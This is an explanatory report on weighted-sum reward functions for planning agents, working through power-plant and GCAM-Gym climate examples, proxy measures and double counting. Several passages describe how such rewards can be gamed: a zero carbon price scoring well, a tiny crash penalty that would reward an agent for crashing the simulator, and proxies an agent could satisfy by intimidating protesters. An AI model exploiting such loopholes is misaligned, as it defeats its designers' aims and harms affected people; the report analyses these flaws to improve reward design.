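# Weighted-sum rewards for planning agents: social and environmental penalties, the choice of weights, and how specifications fail

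## What a weighted-sum reward is and how it encodes values

A weighted-sum reward combines several measurements of an outcome into a single score. The designer might measure the income an outcome brings in, the carbon dioxide it emits and the number of households it forces to move, then multiply each measurement by a fixed weight and add up the results. A computer then searches for the course of action with the highest total. This method is close to a default in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial which actions earn reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine using the example of a hydroelectric reservoir. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for power output and a penalty for every time step in which farmers go short of water,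 then runs the system and changes the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a fixed weighted sum the standard approach for language models whose answers must be correct and also meet other demands, such as brevity or a set format.

### The parts of the sum

A planning agent is a system that chooses actions over time to maximise a stated objective. It may search through possible plans, learn by trial and error, or be a language model. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions; this report uses "public policy" for law and regulation. At each step the agent receives a number called the reward, and the return is the total reward over the whole run. Designers often discount the return, so that a reward *k* steps away counts γᵏ as much as one now, for some γ below 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away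 keeps about 36% of its value.

When the agent has several aims, the weighted sum turns them into one reward:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each reward term *r* is one measured quantity, and each *w* is the weight that multiplies it. A term that enters the sum with a negative sign is a penalty. A rule that turns several quantities into one number is called a scalarisation, and the weighted sum is the linear case.

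Suppose a regional authority needs new generating capacity and is considering three plans. The figures are invented, and each is a total over the planning period.

| Plan | Income | CO₂ emitted | Households displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $100M | 500 kilotonnes | 0 |
| Hydro | $90M | 50 kilotonnes | 400 |
| Wind with storage | $60M | 20 kilotonnes | 20 |

Coal earns the most and displaces nobody, but it emits ten times as much as hydro. Wind emits the least and earns the least. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one, and the plans that no other plan dominates make up the Pareto front. None of these three plans dominates another, so all three are on the front. A second coal plant that earned $80M, emitted 600 kilotonnes and displaced ten households would not be on it, because the first coal plan is better on every aim. The authority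 could reject the second coal plant without deciding how much money, carbon and homes matter relative to one another, but it has to decide that to choose among the other three.

A weighted-sum reward can count income at face value and subtract a price for each tonne of carbon dioxide and each displaced household. Scores here and below are in millions of dollars. At $50 a tonne, coal's 500,000 tonnes cost $25M, leaving a score of 75. Hydro loses $2.5M for carbon and, at $50,000 a household, $20M for displacement, leaving a score of 67.5.

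| Price per tonne | Price per household | Coal | Hydro | Wind with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | **75** | 67.5 | 58 |
| $190 | $50,000 | 5 | **60.5** | 55.2 |
| $190 | $100,000 | 5 | 40.5 | **54.2** |

Each plan has the highest reward in one row. The physical facts are the same in every row, and the agent always picks the plan with the largest reward, so whether it chooses a coal plant or a wind farm here depends only on the two weights.

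### Weights as exchange rates

If all the weights in the first row are multiplied by ten, the scores become 750, 675 and 580, and coal still has the highest score by the same proportion. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) explains geometrically that only the direction of the weight vector matters, not its length, so a designer with *n* weights has *n* − 1 real choices to make. The training formula that Wang and colleagues analyse for language models takes each answer's weighted score, subtracts the average for a group of answers to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result doesn't change.

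That leaves the ratio between weights, which is an exchange rate that determines how much of one quantity the agent will give up for one unit of another. In the power example, the designer set two of these rates directly, dollars per tonne of carbon and dollars per household. Together they imply a third rate, between households and carbon. Sparing one household justifies emitting 1,000 extra tonnes in the first row but only 263 in the second. A designer who raised the carbon price out of concern for the climate has also, perhaps without noticing, cut the value of a family's home, measured in carbon, by nearly three quarters.

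The reference term doesn't have to be money. As *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) points out, any of the objectives can serve. If the authority measured everything in tonnes, counting a household as 1,000 tonnes and a million dollars as 20,000, it would build the same plant.

*Comparing Socially-Equitable Renewable Energy Budget Allocation MDP Policies* (Kinnarkar, Akhra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a public planner with $3,000M to spend on power plants in eight US cities over twenty decisions. The reward multiplies spending in millions of dollars by −0.02, the share of demand met in low-income cities by 200, and the share of demand met by renewables across all the cities by 80. A one-percentage-point increase in the low-income share therefore adds 2 to the reward, enough to offset $100M of spending. The same increase in the renewable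 share offsets $40M.

Those rates apply within a single step, and they understate how much the planner will spend for coverage, because spending enters the return once while coverage enters at every step for which it lasts. Reading a weight as a price therefore requires counting how many times its term enters the total. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Kinnarkar and colleagues use, a point of low-income coverage gained at the first of twenty decisions and held through the last counts 12.8 times, which makes it worth about $1.3 billion, more than two fifths of the whole budget. This probably partly explains why the best-scoring policy in their US test spent $2,962M of its $3,000M. An earlier version of the model, in *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (Kinnarkar and Arief, 2025), gave the planner a reward of 0.15 at every step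 for each million still unspent. The 2026 model instead charges for spending when it occurs, to avoid making it optimal to do nothing and keep the money.

### Adding over time and over chance

The weighted sum has a property that most other scoring rules lack. A designer can weight the rewards at every step and add up the results, or add up each quantity over the whole run and weight the totals at the end, and the answer is the same. It also survives uncertainty, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write it as

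w · E[Σ γᵏ rₖ] = E[Σ γᵏ (w · rₖ)]

where **r** is now the list of all the terms at a step and **w** the list of weights. On the left are the weighted expected totals, and on the right the expected total of the weighted rewards.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish between maximising the value of the average outcome and maximising the average value of individual outcomes. The second suits a medical patient, who will go through only one course of treatment. With a weighted sum, the two are equal. Suppose the hydro plan's reservoir has an even chance of displacing 300 households or 500. At $50,000 per household, the penalty is $15M or $25M. The average is $20M, which is also the penalty for the expected 400 households. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes this equivalence for its own baseline, a task reward plus a weighted ethical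 penalty.

This is convenient, but it implies risk neutrality. A 50% chance of displacing 800 households, and otherwise none, scores the same as displacing 400 for certain. Some authorities would accept this, while others would be appalled.

With a non-linear rule, scoring the totals is no longer equivalent to adding up the scores for each step. Roijers and colleagues give an example with two aims, each with a target of 3, and a score that depends mainly on how far the worse aim falls short. An agent earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next. The totals are (3, 3), which the rule gives a perfect score of 0. Scoring each step separately gives −1.515 twice, or −3.03 in total, so an agent that looked only at step-by-step scores would reject a plan that meets both targets.

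Even the linear rule needs every term to share one discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever has a value of 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing today then working from tomorrow 3.20, so the agent plays today. It faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, the plan it ranked last. Pitis proves more generally that when aims differ in how they discount the future, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine them consistently. This affects any planner whose designer wants to discount income steeply and climate damage gently, because a sum of per-step rewards allows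 only one discount rate.

### What the designer decides by writing the sum

Some researchers treat a list of weights as a literal statement of values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a society in which each member's "value system" is a set of weights over value-based rewards, and tries to recover those weights from behaviour. However, the weights are only part of what a designer decides.

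The designer chooses which terms to include before setting any weights, and an omitted harm has a weight of zero, however strongly the designer might feel about it if asked. If we drop the household term from the power example, then at $190 a tonne hydro wins with 80.5, against 56.2 for wind and 5 for coal. It would win by the same margin if the reservoir displaced 4,000 households instead of 400. Even with the household term, the example has no term for fish, the valley under the reservoir or the health of people living downwind of the coal plant, so the agent will sacrifice any of these for a higher reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models this problem by assuming that gains on the listed attributes eventually require losses on the unlisted ones, and shows conditions under which the damage then grows without limit.

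Even when a reward includes the right attributes, its designer must still decide how to trade them off. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that runs a restaurant with accurate data on the only two attributes in its objective, meals served and customer satisfaction. If the trade-off between them is wrong, the plan that scores best can be to serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing. Such trade-offs are often set where few people would look for them. The controller for heated buildings in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an emissions term to a comfort term, and a coefficient of 0.001 on emissions determines how much warmth the occupants give up for cleaner air. Hayes and colleagues object to engineers choosing such numbers, more on political grounds than technical ones. The engineer has to guess both how the agent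 will respond and what the people entitled to decide would prefer, such as the government in the reservoir example. Hayes and colleagues think AI engineers should not have that responsibility for important decisions.

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one aim can always offset harm on another, whatever the weights. At $190 a tonne and $100,000 a household, wind beats coal by $49.2M. If the price of power rose and coal's income went from $100M to $150M, coal would win by $55M to $54.2M with the same emissions. (For simplicity, this example keeps wind's income fixed.) The penalty per unit of harm also stays constant as the harm grows, so the four-hundredth household adds the same $100,000 as the first.

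da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, call such a rule "fully compensatory". They compare a country that scores 0.5 on each of two indicators with one that scores 1 and 0. The equally weighted average is 0.5 for both, so the index treats total failure on one count as no worse than a middling result on each. Multiplying the scores together and taking the root, as the Human Development Index does, changes the rate of exchange as the balance shifts: at 0.5 and 0.5, a small loss on one indicator needs an equal gain on the other, while at 0.1 and 0.9 it needs a gain nine times as large. da Silva Vieira and colleagues prefer rules that limit substitution, but they say plainly that this preference rests on premises, namely that human needs are only weakly substitutable and that nothing manufactured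 can replace certain natural systems. Someone who rejects those premises can defend the constant rate. It also seems easier to defend for some harms than for others. One more tonne of carbon dioxide from one power plant does about as much damage as the tonne before it, whereas a village that has lost most of its households may stop being a village.

A weighted sum assumes that the things in it are comparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a scalar reward presupposes a ranking of every pair of outcomes. A person who thinks that justice and happiness have no common measure cannot express that view as a reward. Their argument builds on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022), which examines exactly which requirements a goal must meet before maximising a single reward can express it, and neither affirms nor refutes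 the idea that all goals qualify. Others take firmer positions. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a scalar reward is general enough to represent weighted combinations of objectives, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies directly, disputing whether this suffices. A power planning authority may sincerely hold that displacing a household can't be measured against other outcomes, but it must still give the agent a number for it.

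### Why designers use it anyway

Rewards are combined in a weighted sum mostly because standard planning and learning algorithms then work. These algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. That split needs returns that add up over time, and the weighted sum supplies them. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists the weighted sum among its examples and describes it as equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the summed reward. Roijers and colleagues add that there is then an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, without needing memory or randomness. *QoS-aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management* (2025), a paper on radio networks, notes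 that the linear form takes little computation and is easy to implement, provided the preset weights capture the trade-offs.

A weighted sum also guarantees that the plan with the highest total is on the Pareto front, provided every weight is positive and harms are counted as negative quantities. Any plan that dominated this plan would do at least as well on every term and better on at least one, so its total would be higher. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites this as a classical result. The converse fails because some plans on the front may not have the highest total under any choice of weights.

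A weighted sum also lets readers see how much each term contributes to the total. In the last row of the table, wind leads hydro by $13.7M because it earns $30M less but saves $5.7M in carbon and $38M in displacement. A critic who thinks $100,000 a household is absurd can see which number to dispute. Hayes and colleagues are less impressed, because a trained agent often learns only the total. If such an agent drives into a vase, its output may show that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, but not why. The advantage therefore holds only if the designer records the terms separately.

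Shi and Knox also choose a linear form, partly because it is interpretable. They repeat another defence of it from earlier work on learning rewards from behaviour, which is that the sum must be linear in its terms, but the terms can be any function of the facts. If the authority thinks displacement gets worse as it mounts, it can add a term that counts only the households beyond the hundredth, which raises the penalty per household from that point. This partly answers the objection to a constant penalty per unit of harm. Enough income can still outweigh any finite harm, though more is needed.

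In some settings the linear form is right. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals, each with a market price per kilo. The weighted sum is the mine's revenue, and the weights are prices the owner can look up. Carbon also has a market price in some places, but there is no market price for displacing a household.

The most principled argument for the sum is a theorem from welfare economics by John Harsanyi, which Pitis restates. Suppose that each person's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the combined preference obeys them too, and that whenever everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preference is also indifferent. Then the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. The theorem does not supply the weights, and it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.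 Harsanyi's sum adds people's utilities, so tonnes, dollars and households matter only through their effect on those utilities. To get from his sum to the power planner's, a designer has to assume that the damage rises linearly with the number of tonnes and households.

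## A climate-policy reward with four weighted terms, taken apart

*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment for climate planning in which an agent sets a worldwide carbon price. The agent chooses seven prices, one for each five-year period from 2025 to 2060, between zero and $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Each price feeds into GCAM, a simulator that links energy, water, land, climate and the economy. A higher price makes power from fossil fuels more expensive, which shifts generation to other sources and cuts demand for electricity. The agent's penalty for warming grows with the square of the number of degrees above a threshold.

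Zhang and colleagues built the environment to compare search methods, and they make no recommendations to governments. But they published every weight, scale factor and definition, so a reader can work out which trade-offs the agent will make.

### The formula

The reward for each period is

r = 0.40·climate + 0.30·cost + 0.15·equity + 0.15·stability

and the return is the sum over the seven periods, with no discounting. None of the four terms can rise above zero, so a perfect return would be 0.

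| Term | Weight | Value in one period | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0.40 | −(T − 1.5)² if T is above 1.5, otherwise 0 | T: simulated global temperature, °C |
| Cost | 0.30 | −10 × C | C: carbon revenue divided by economic output, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 |
| Equity | 0.15 | −G | G: Gini coefficient of emissions per person across five world regions |
| Stability | 0.15 | −5 × (E − 0.05) if E is above 0.05, otherwise 0 | E: proportional rise in the electricity price since the previous period |

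The Gini coefficient measures inequality. With five regions, it runs from 0, when every region emits the same amount per person, to 0.8, when one region produces all the emissions.

The scale factors of 10 and 5 inside the terms count as much as the weights outside them, so someone who saw only the four weights might wrongly conclude that climate matters a third more than cost. When the terms are multiplied out, C has a coefficient of 3 and G a coefficient of 0.15.

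### What the agent will trade

Suppose carbon revenue equals 1% of output for one period. The agent loses 0.30 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.03 of return. Each of the following changes, lasting one period, costs the same:

| Change | Return lost |
|---|---|
| Carbon revenue higher by 1% of output | 0.03 |
| About 0.075 °C more warming, starting from 2.0 °C | 0.03 |
| About 0.0375 °C more warming, starting from 2.5 °C | 0.03 |
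| A Gini coefficient higher by 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Four more percentage points on an electricity price rise already above 5% | 0.03 |

The two temperature rows differ because the climate penalty squares the warming above 1.5 °C. Its slope is 0.40 × 2 × (T − 1.5), which is 0.40 per degree at 2.0 °C and 0.80 per degree at 2.5 °C, so avoiding a small amount of warming is worth twice as much to the agent at 2.5 °C. At 1.6 °C, removing the last 0.1 °C of excess warming is worth 0.004, or about 0.13% of one period's output, and below 1.5 °C further cooling is worth nothing.

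These rates depend on how long a change lasts, as do the coverage terms in the power-plant model of Kinnarkar and colleagues. Avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming near 2.0 °C is worth about 0.04 per period. The total is about 0.28 if the agent achieves this in the first of the seven periods and sustains it, but only about 0.04 if it does so in the last. The reward has no discount rate, but it leaves out any effects after 2060.

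A Gini difference of 0.1 that lasts all seven periods lowers the reward by 0.105, the same as losing half a per cent of output in every period. Grunewald, Jakob and Mouratiadou (2014), in *Decomposing inequality in CO2 emissions*, found that the Gini coefficient of emissions per person across 90 countries declined from about 0.6 in 1971 to slightly above 0.4. If an agent could bring about an equally large fall at the start and hold it to 2060, it would gain 0.21, the same as avoiding a loss of 1% of output in each period. The comparison is loose because GCAM-Gym uses five regions, not 90 countries.

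The stability term depends on how a change is spread over time as well as on its size. An electricity price that rises by exactly 5% in every period is 41% higher by 2060, but the agent incurs no penalty. The same rise in a single period would incur a penalty of about 0.27, equivalent to 9% of one period's output. A household that can't afford the 2060 price may not care how quickly it rose, but a factory that needs time to replace its equipment would.

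### Revenue as a stand-in for cost

Carbon revenue is the carbon price multiplied by the tonnes that people still emit. Most of a climate policy's cost to an economy comes from the tonnes they stop emitting, because cutting those emissions means retiring plants early, switching to more expensive fuels and going without some things.

The three power plans from the previous section show how much these measures can differ. At $190 a tonne, the authority would owe $95M in carbon tax under the coal plan, $9.5M under hydro and $3.8M under wind. Measured by tax revenue, wind is the cheapest response to the tax and coal is by far the most expensive. Measured by income given up relative to coal, keeping coal costs nothing, hydro costs $10M and wind costs $40M.

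The gap widens as the price rises. Suppose an invented world economy has $100 trillion of yearly output and 40 billion tonnes of emissions, and each $100 on the carbon price eliminates another 10 billion tonnes. If each tonne costs a little more to cut than the one before, the average tonne cut costs half the carbon price.

| Carbon price | Tonnes still emitted | Carbon revenue | Cost of the cuts | Return lost per period |
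|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 billion | $3 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 0.09 |
| $200 | 20 billion | $4 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.12 |
| $300 | 10 billion | $3 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 0.09 |
| $400 | 0 | 0 | $8 trillion | 0 |

The agent loses the same amount at $100 as at $300, although the cuts cost nine times as much at the higher price. At $400 the cuts cost more than in any other row, and the penalty vanishes. Beyond $200, a higher price improves both the climate term and the cost term, so the agent no longer faces a trade-off. This follows from the formula, and Zhang and colleagues do not report an agent exploiting it. But the effect could occur within their time span. *Global Economic Consequences of Deploying Bioenergy with Carbon Capture and Storage (BECCS)* (2016), which also used GCAM, found that carbon tax revenue peaks by mid-century in a world committed to 2 °C, and that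 BECCS always needs a net subsidy. Because of its floor at zero, GCAM-Gym would not show such a subsidy once removals exceeded emissions.

Economists who work on these models have warned against similar shortcuts. Paltsev, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring the Cost of Climate Policy*, compare abatement to milk. The total cost of either depends on how much of it the economy produces, which you can't tell from the price per unit. They also caution against estimating the cost from the number of emission allowances a government issues, which is close to what a revenue measure does. They explain that this is tempting because allowances are easy to count, while measuring abatement requires estimating what emissions would have been without the policy.

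A second difficulty is that revenue is transferred rather than lost. A government can return it to households or use it to lower other taxes, and Paltsev and colleagues note that lowering other taxes would reduce the cost of the policy. GCAM-Gym subtracts the same penalty whether the government does this or wastes the money.

The designers had no single correct cost measure to adopt instead. IAMC's *Policy*, part of a shared archive of documentation for climate-economy models, describes the cost of cutting emissions as "not uniquely defined". IAMC's *Snapshot of GCAM* lists one cost measure for version 7.0 of the simulator, the area under the marginal abatement cost curve, which the fourth column of the table above calculates. This measure can understate the full cost, because a carbon price adds to the distortions that existing energy taxes already cause. *Cost Concepts for Climate Change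 Mitigation* (Paltsev and Capros, 2013) cites earlier work in which the full cost in countries with high energy taxes was 2.5 to 4.5 times the area under the curve. Paltsev and Capros prefer to measure the change in household consumption or the change in welfare, which counts leisure as well as consumption.

Even among accepted measures of policy cost, the choice affects how much warming an agent will accept to avoid that cost. For one scenario of US emission limits, Paltsev and colleagues put the 2050 cost at 2.5% of welfare, 3.5% of consumption or 3.7% of GDP. In GCAM-Gym's cost term, the welfare figure would reduce the period's reward by 0.076 and the GDP figure by 0.111. An agent penalized for lost GDP would therefore accept nearly 50% more warming to avoid the same policy than one penalized for lost welfare.

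Zhang and colleagues call their figure a proxy and say it measures accumulated revenue relative to output, not lost consumption or welfare. They also have not independently confirmed that revenue and output are in the same monetary unit. GCAM's carbon market uses 1990 dollars. If the output figure were in dollars worth half as much, true revenue of 1% of output would register as 0.5% and reduce the return by 0.015 instead of 0.03.

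### Equal emissions as a stand-in for fairness

The equity term has the smallest coefficient and probably the least accurate name of the four. Zhang and colleagues say that it measures neither inequality within regions nor the distribution of policy costs. A carbon price that bankrupted the poorest region would leave the term unchanged if the ratios of emissions per person between regions stayed the same.

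Suppose five regions emit 1, 3, 5, 8 and 13 tonnes per person, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.387. If the lowest emitter triples its emissions to 3 tonnes, the coefficient falls to 0.313. The highest emitter would have to cut from 13 tonnes to about 8.4 to produce the same fall. The agent gains 0.078 over seven periods either way, though the extra emissions in the first case would also add to the climate penalty. Rewarding the increase may be reasonable if people in the region have just got electricity, but the term gives the same reward if the region has let its power stations get dirtier.

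The Gini penalty also behaves oddly when emissions are near zero. The Gini coefficient depends on proportions, so halving every region's emissions does not change it. If four regions reach zero and the fifth still emits a tenth of a tonne per person, the coefficient is at its maximum of 0.8, and the agent loses 0.12 in that period, as much as it would for 4% of output. When the fifth region also reaches zero, the code sets the coefficient to 0 and the penalty disappears. Again, this follows from the formula and Zhang and colleagues did not observe it, but a successful decarbonisation could pass through that state before every region reaches zero.

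An emissions Gini can still carry some information about fairness. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) calculated one for twelve regions to examine the results, not as part of the reward. The path they selected for strong climate performance had more unequal emissions on average than their compromise path, and they suggest that developing countries may have had to hold emissions down despite their need to grow. If so, the index rose for a reason that many people would call unfair. They still conclude that fair policy design needs separate equity objectives, with a score built from outputs such as each region's climate damage and abatement cost. The next section discusses how a designer might choose such quantities in general.

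### Doing nothing scores well

Zhang and colleagues tested seven systems in three settings, with ten random seeds per setting, for a total of 3,210 attempted simulations. In the first setting, they tested whether a system could keep the 2060 temperature at or below 2 °C, and at what cost. The table gives each system's typical best return in that setting, calculated by taking its best return from each seed and averaging the middle half of those ten values.

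| System | How it sets prices | Attempts per seed | Typical best return | Seeds that met 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Breeds new price schedules from the best of the last batch | 24 | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| Language model plus Gaussian process | Starts from ten schedules by a language model, then searches as below | 24 | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| PPO | Follows a policy learned by trial in a mock simulator | 5 | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
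| Gaussian-process search | Fits a statistical model to past scores and tries promising schedules | 24 | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | Draws rising price paths at random | 24 | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model alone | Reads the latest observations and picks the next price | 3 | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Fixed schedules | Tries three preset price paths | 3 | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, set a carbon price of zero in every period of every run, and the simulated temperature reached 2.256 °C each time. Yet PPO's score of −0.850 is better than the typical best score of random search or Gaussian-process search, both of which found schedules that met the target in most or all seeds. The differences are small, since the 95% intervals for both search methods just reach −0.85.

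The formula helps to explain this. In the last period, the climate term subtracts 0.229 from the reward at 2.256 °C and 0.100 at 2.0 °C, so hitting the target exactly raises the reward by 0.129 there. The cheapest schedules with which Gaussian-process search met the target typically collected carbon revenue averaging 1.3% of output over the 35 years, which carries a total penalty of about 0.27. The agent has to recover the other 0.15 or so through cooler temperatures in earlier periods, or through the equity and stability terms. Otherwise it would have scored higher by leaving the price at zero. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts carbon-pricing revenue at $107 billion in 2025, about 0.1% of world output. At GCAM-Gym's rate, the penalty for that share would be 0.003 per period.

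The reward does not include the 2 °C target, so moving from 2.01 °C to 1.99 °C in one period earns an agent 0.008, with no bonus for crossing the target. Zhang and colleagues apply the target afterwards as a pass-or-fail test. A seed passes if any of its completed runs ends at or below 2 °C, even if another run has a better return. Random search tries 24 scattered price paths, so it has a good chance of including a very high one that passes the test but has a poor return. An agent can also meet the target more often while its returns fall. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the feedback by one period, the language model working alone met the target in eight seeds instead of six, but the median change in its best return was slightly negative. A planner that has to stay below 2 °C would need that limit written into the problem, an approach covered in a later section.

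Some plans score higher under this reward than doing nothing. CMA-ES typically reached −0.708, well above the −0.850 for a zero price, and in all ten seeds it found schedules that met the target, with revenue averaging just under 1% of output. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on a simplified stand-in for GCAM and then froze it, so it did not learn to favour a zero price from GCAM itself. The result is better evidence about the reward than about PPO, because a zero price gets the same score in their recorded runs whichever system chooses it.

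### Crashes and faulty temperatures

Of the 3,210 attempts, 717 failed, nearly all because the simulator could not solve its equations. The penalty for failure looks too small. The environment ends the run and replaces the usual terms with 1.5 times the worst value that each has taken so far, starting from −0.001. An agent that crashed the simulator in the first period would therefore finish with a return of −0.0015, far above the −0.708 that the best method typically achieved by completing the task. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their rankings by counting only completed runs, and the code they inspected for CMA-ES and the Gaussian-process searches gives a failed run a score of about minus one million. The language model did receive the environment's raw rewards as it worked, but it completed 79 of its 90 runs, which doesn't suggest that it exploited the small penalty. An agent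 trained directly on those rewards would have a strong incentive to crash the simulator.

The temperature readings are a more serious problem, because a carbon price should reduce warming. The fixed schedules that ran to completion collected substantial carbon revenue but ended at 2.415 °C, hotter than the run with no carbon price. These schedules trailed PPO by 0.379, of which the cost term explains 0.265 and the hotter final reading another 0.106.

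Zhang and colleagues audited the software and found that a routine meant to check the simulator's solution was altering the simulation's state. They reran two schedules with the routine switched off. The temperature under the zero-price schedule changed only from 2.256 °C to 2.291 °C. Under a schedule from Gaussian-process search, the temperature rose from −0.66 °C to 1.96 °C, and the carbon dioxide concentration rose from 114 parts per million, less than half the pre-industrial level, to 468. The climate term has a floor at 1.5 °C, so the reading of −0.66 °C was scored the same as 1.5 °C. The correction would still add 0.086 to that schedule's penalty in the final period, which is more than the gap of 0.050 between PPO and Gaussian-process search.

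The zero point of the temperature scale is also uncertain. JGCRI's *Identifiers for variables associated with the temperature component*, documentation for the climate model inside GCAM, defines the reading as an anomaly, the difference from a reference period. Zhang and colleagues could not independently establish which period applies to their runs, so a reading of 2 °C may not match the 2 °C in international agreements. If a reading of 2.0 meant 2.2 °C of warming, the correct penalty would be 0.196 per period instead of 0.100.

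For these reasons the rankings are provisional. Zhang and colleagues say that rescoring the winning schedules would not correct the rankings, because the faulty readings also influenced which schedules the searches tried next. They would have to fix the simulator and run the searches again.

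## Choosing the quantities that stand for harm

GCAM-Gym's designers wanted to penalise economic cost and unfairness, but their reward penalises tax revenue and unequal emissions. Any designer who replaces a value with a measurement risks penalising something other than what they intended. Before setting weights, the designer has to work out what matters, find something measurable that tracks it, and check that no harm is counted twice or left out.

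### From aims to measurements

Shi and Knox have the designer list every aim of a task, ask why each one matters, and keep asking until the answers reveal no more basic aim. They take this method from Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who argued in 1992 that people should settle what they value before they compare options. In Shi and Knox's driving example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, so the aim of minimising time replaces them.

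Suppose the regional power authority wants to burn less fuel, emit less carbon dioxide, pay less carbon levy, avoid moving villages and avoid protests. Fuel matters because it costs money and causes emissions, and emissions matter because they damage the climate. Moving a village matters because people lose their homes, land and neighbours. If officials want to avoid protests only because they signal that people are being hurt, the real aim is to avoid hurting people. An agent penalised for protests could avoid the penalty by building where people are too frightened to object.

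The designer then looks for a measurable outcome for each basic aim. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration for time, dollars for cost, and peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for collisions. The collision measure is doubtful because a car that brakes hard to miss a cyclist gets a penalty for preventing a collision. If an aim has no measure, Shi and Knox suggest splitting it into parts that do. If an agent could game a measure, they suggest using several, chosen so that doing well on all of them requires something close to the real aim. A count of displaced households misses farmers who keep their houses but lose their fields, so the authority might also count hectares of flooded farmland, although adding measures increases the overlap between them.

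### Counting one harm twice

Shi and Knox look for overlap by drawing a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In the power example, burning fuel causes carbon dioxide emissions, which cause the authority to owe a carbon levy:

fuel burned → CO₂ emitted → levy paid

Suppose that all emissions come from fuel, including fuel used in construction, and that the designer penalises each of the three quantities at a rate equivalent to $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At $50,000 per household, the scores in millions of dollars are:

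| Quantities penalised | Effective price per tonne | Coal | Hydro | Wind with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ | $50 | **75** | 67.5 | 58 |
| CO₂ and levy | $100 | 50 | **65** | 57 |
| Fuel, CO₂ and levy | $150 | 25 | **62.5** | 56 |

A designer who entered the $50 carbon penalty three times never decided that carbon should cost $150, though hydro may well be the better plan. The duplicates also cut the value of a household from 1,000 tonnes of carbon to 333.

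If the government set the levy equal to the climate damage, the authority's accounts already include that damage, and a separate emissions penalty counts it twice. If the levy covers only part of the damage, a penalty for the remainder is legitimate.

To decide which terms to keep, Shi and Knox define when a selection of quantities "covers" another quantity. A quantity is covered if the designer has selected it, or if it has causes in the graph and the selection covers all of them. The designer then looks for the selection that covers everything of interest at the lowest cost, such as the expense of measurement.

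Suppose cement is a second source of carbon dioxide, and the authority wants to cover both emissions and the levy. Measurement costs 1 for fuel, 3 for cement, 2 for emissions and 1 for the levy. Coverage runs from causes to effects, so the levy covers only itself. Fuel alone is not enough because cement also produces emissions. Fuel and cement together cover both quantities at a cost of 4, but emissions alone do so at a cost of 2, so the authority should penalise only emissions. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox prove that the problem is equivalent to finding the cheapest set of points that blocks every path from the root causes to the quantities of interest, which standard algorithms can do quickly.

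The weak point is the graph. If the designer forgets cement and penalises only fuel, the agent has no reason to use less cement. It also has no reason to capture carbon dioxide at the chimney, even though capture serves the aim and burning less fuel is only a means to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can cause severe misalignment. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the agent also earns a small reward for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, it does better by staying there. Shi and Knox warn against rewarding intermediate behaviour, but their method can still select a cause in place of its effect when the cause is cheaper to measure. They support the method with proofs, not experiments, so it isn't clear how often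 this would matter in practice.

### What urban-planning agents measure

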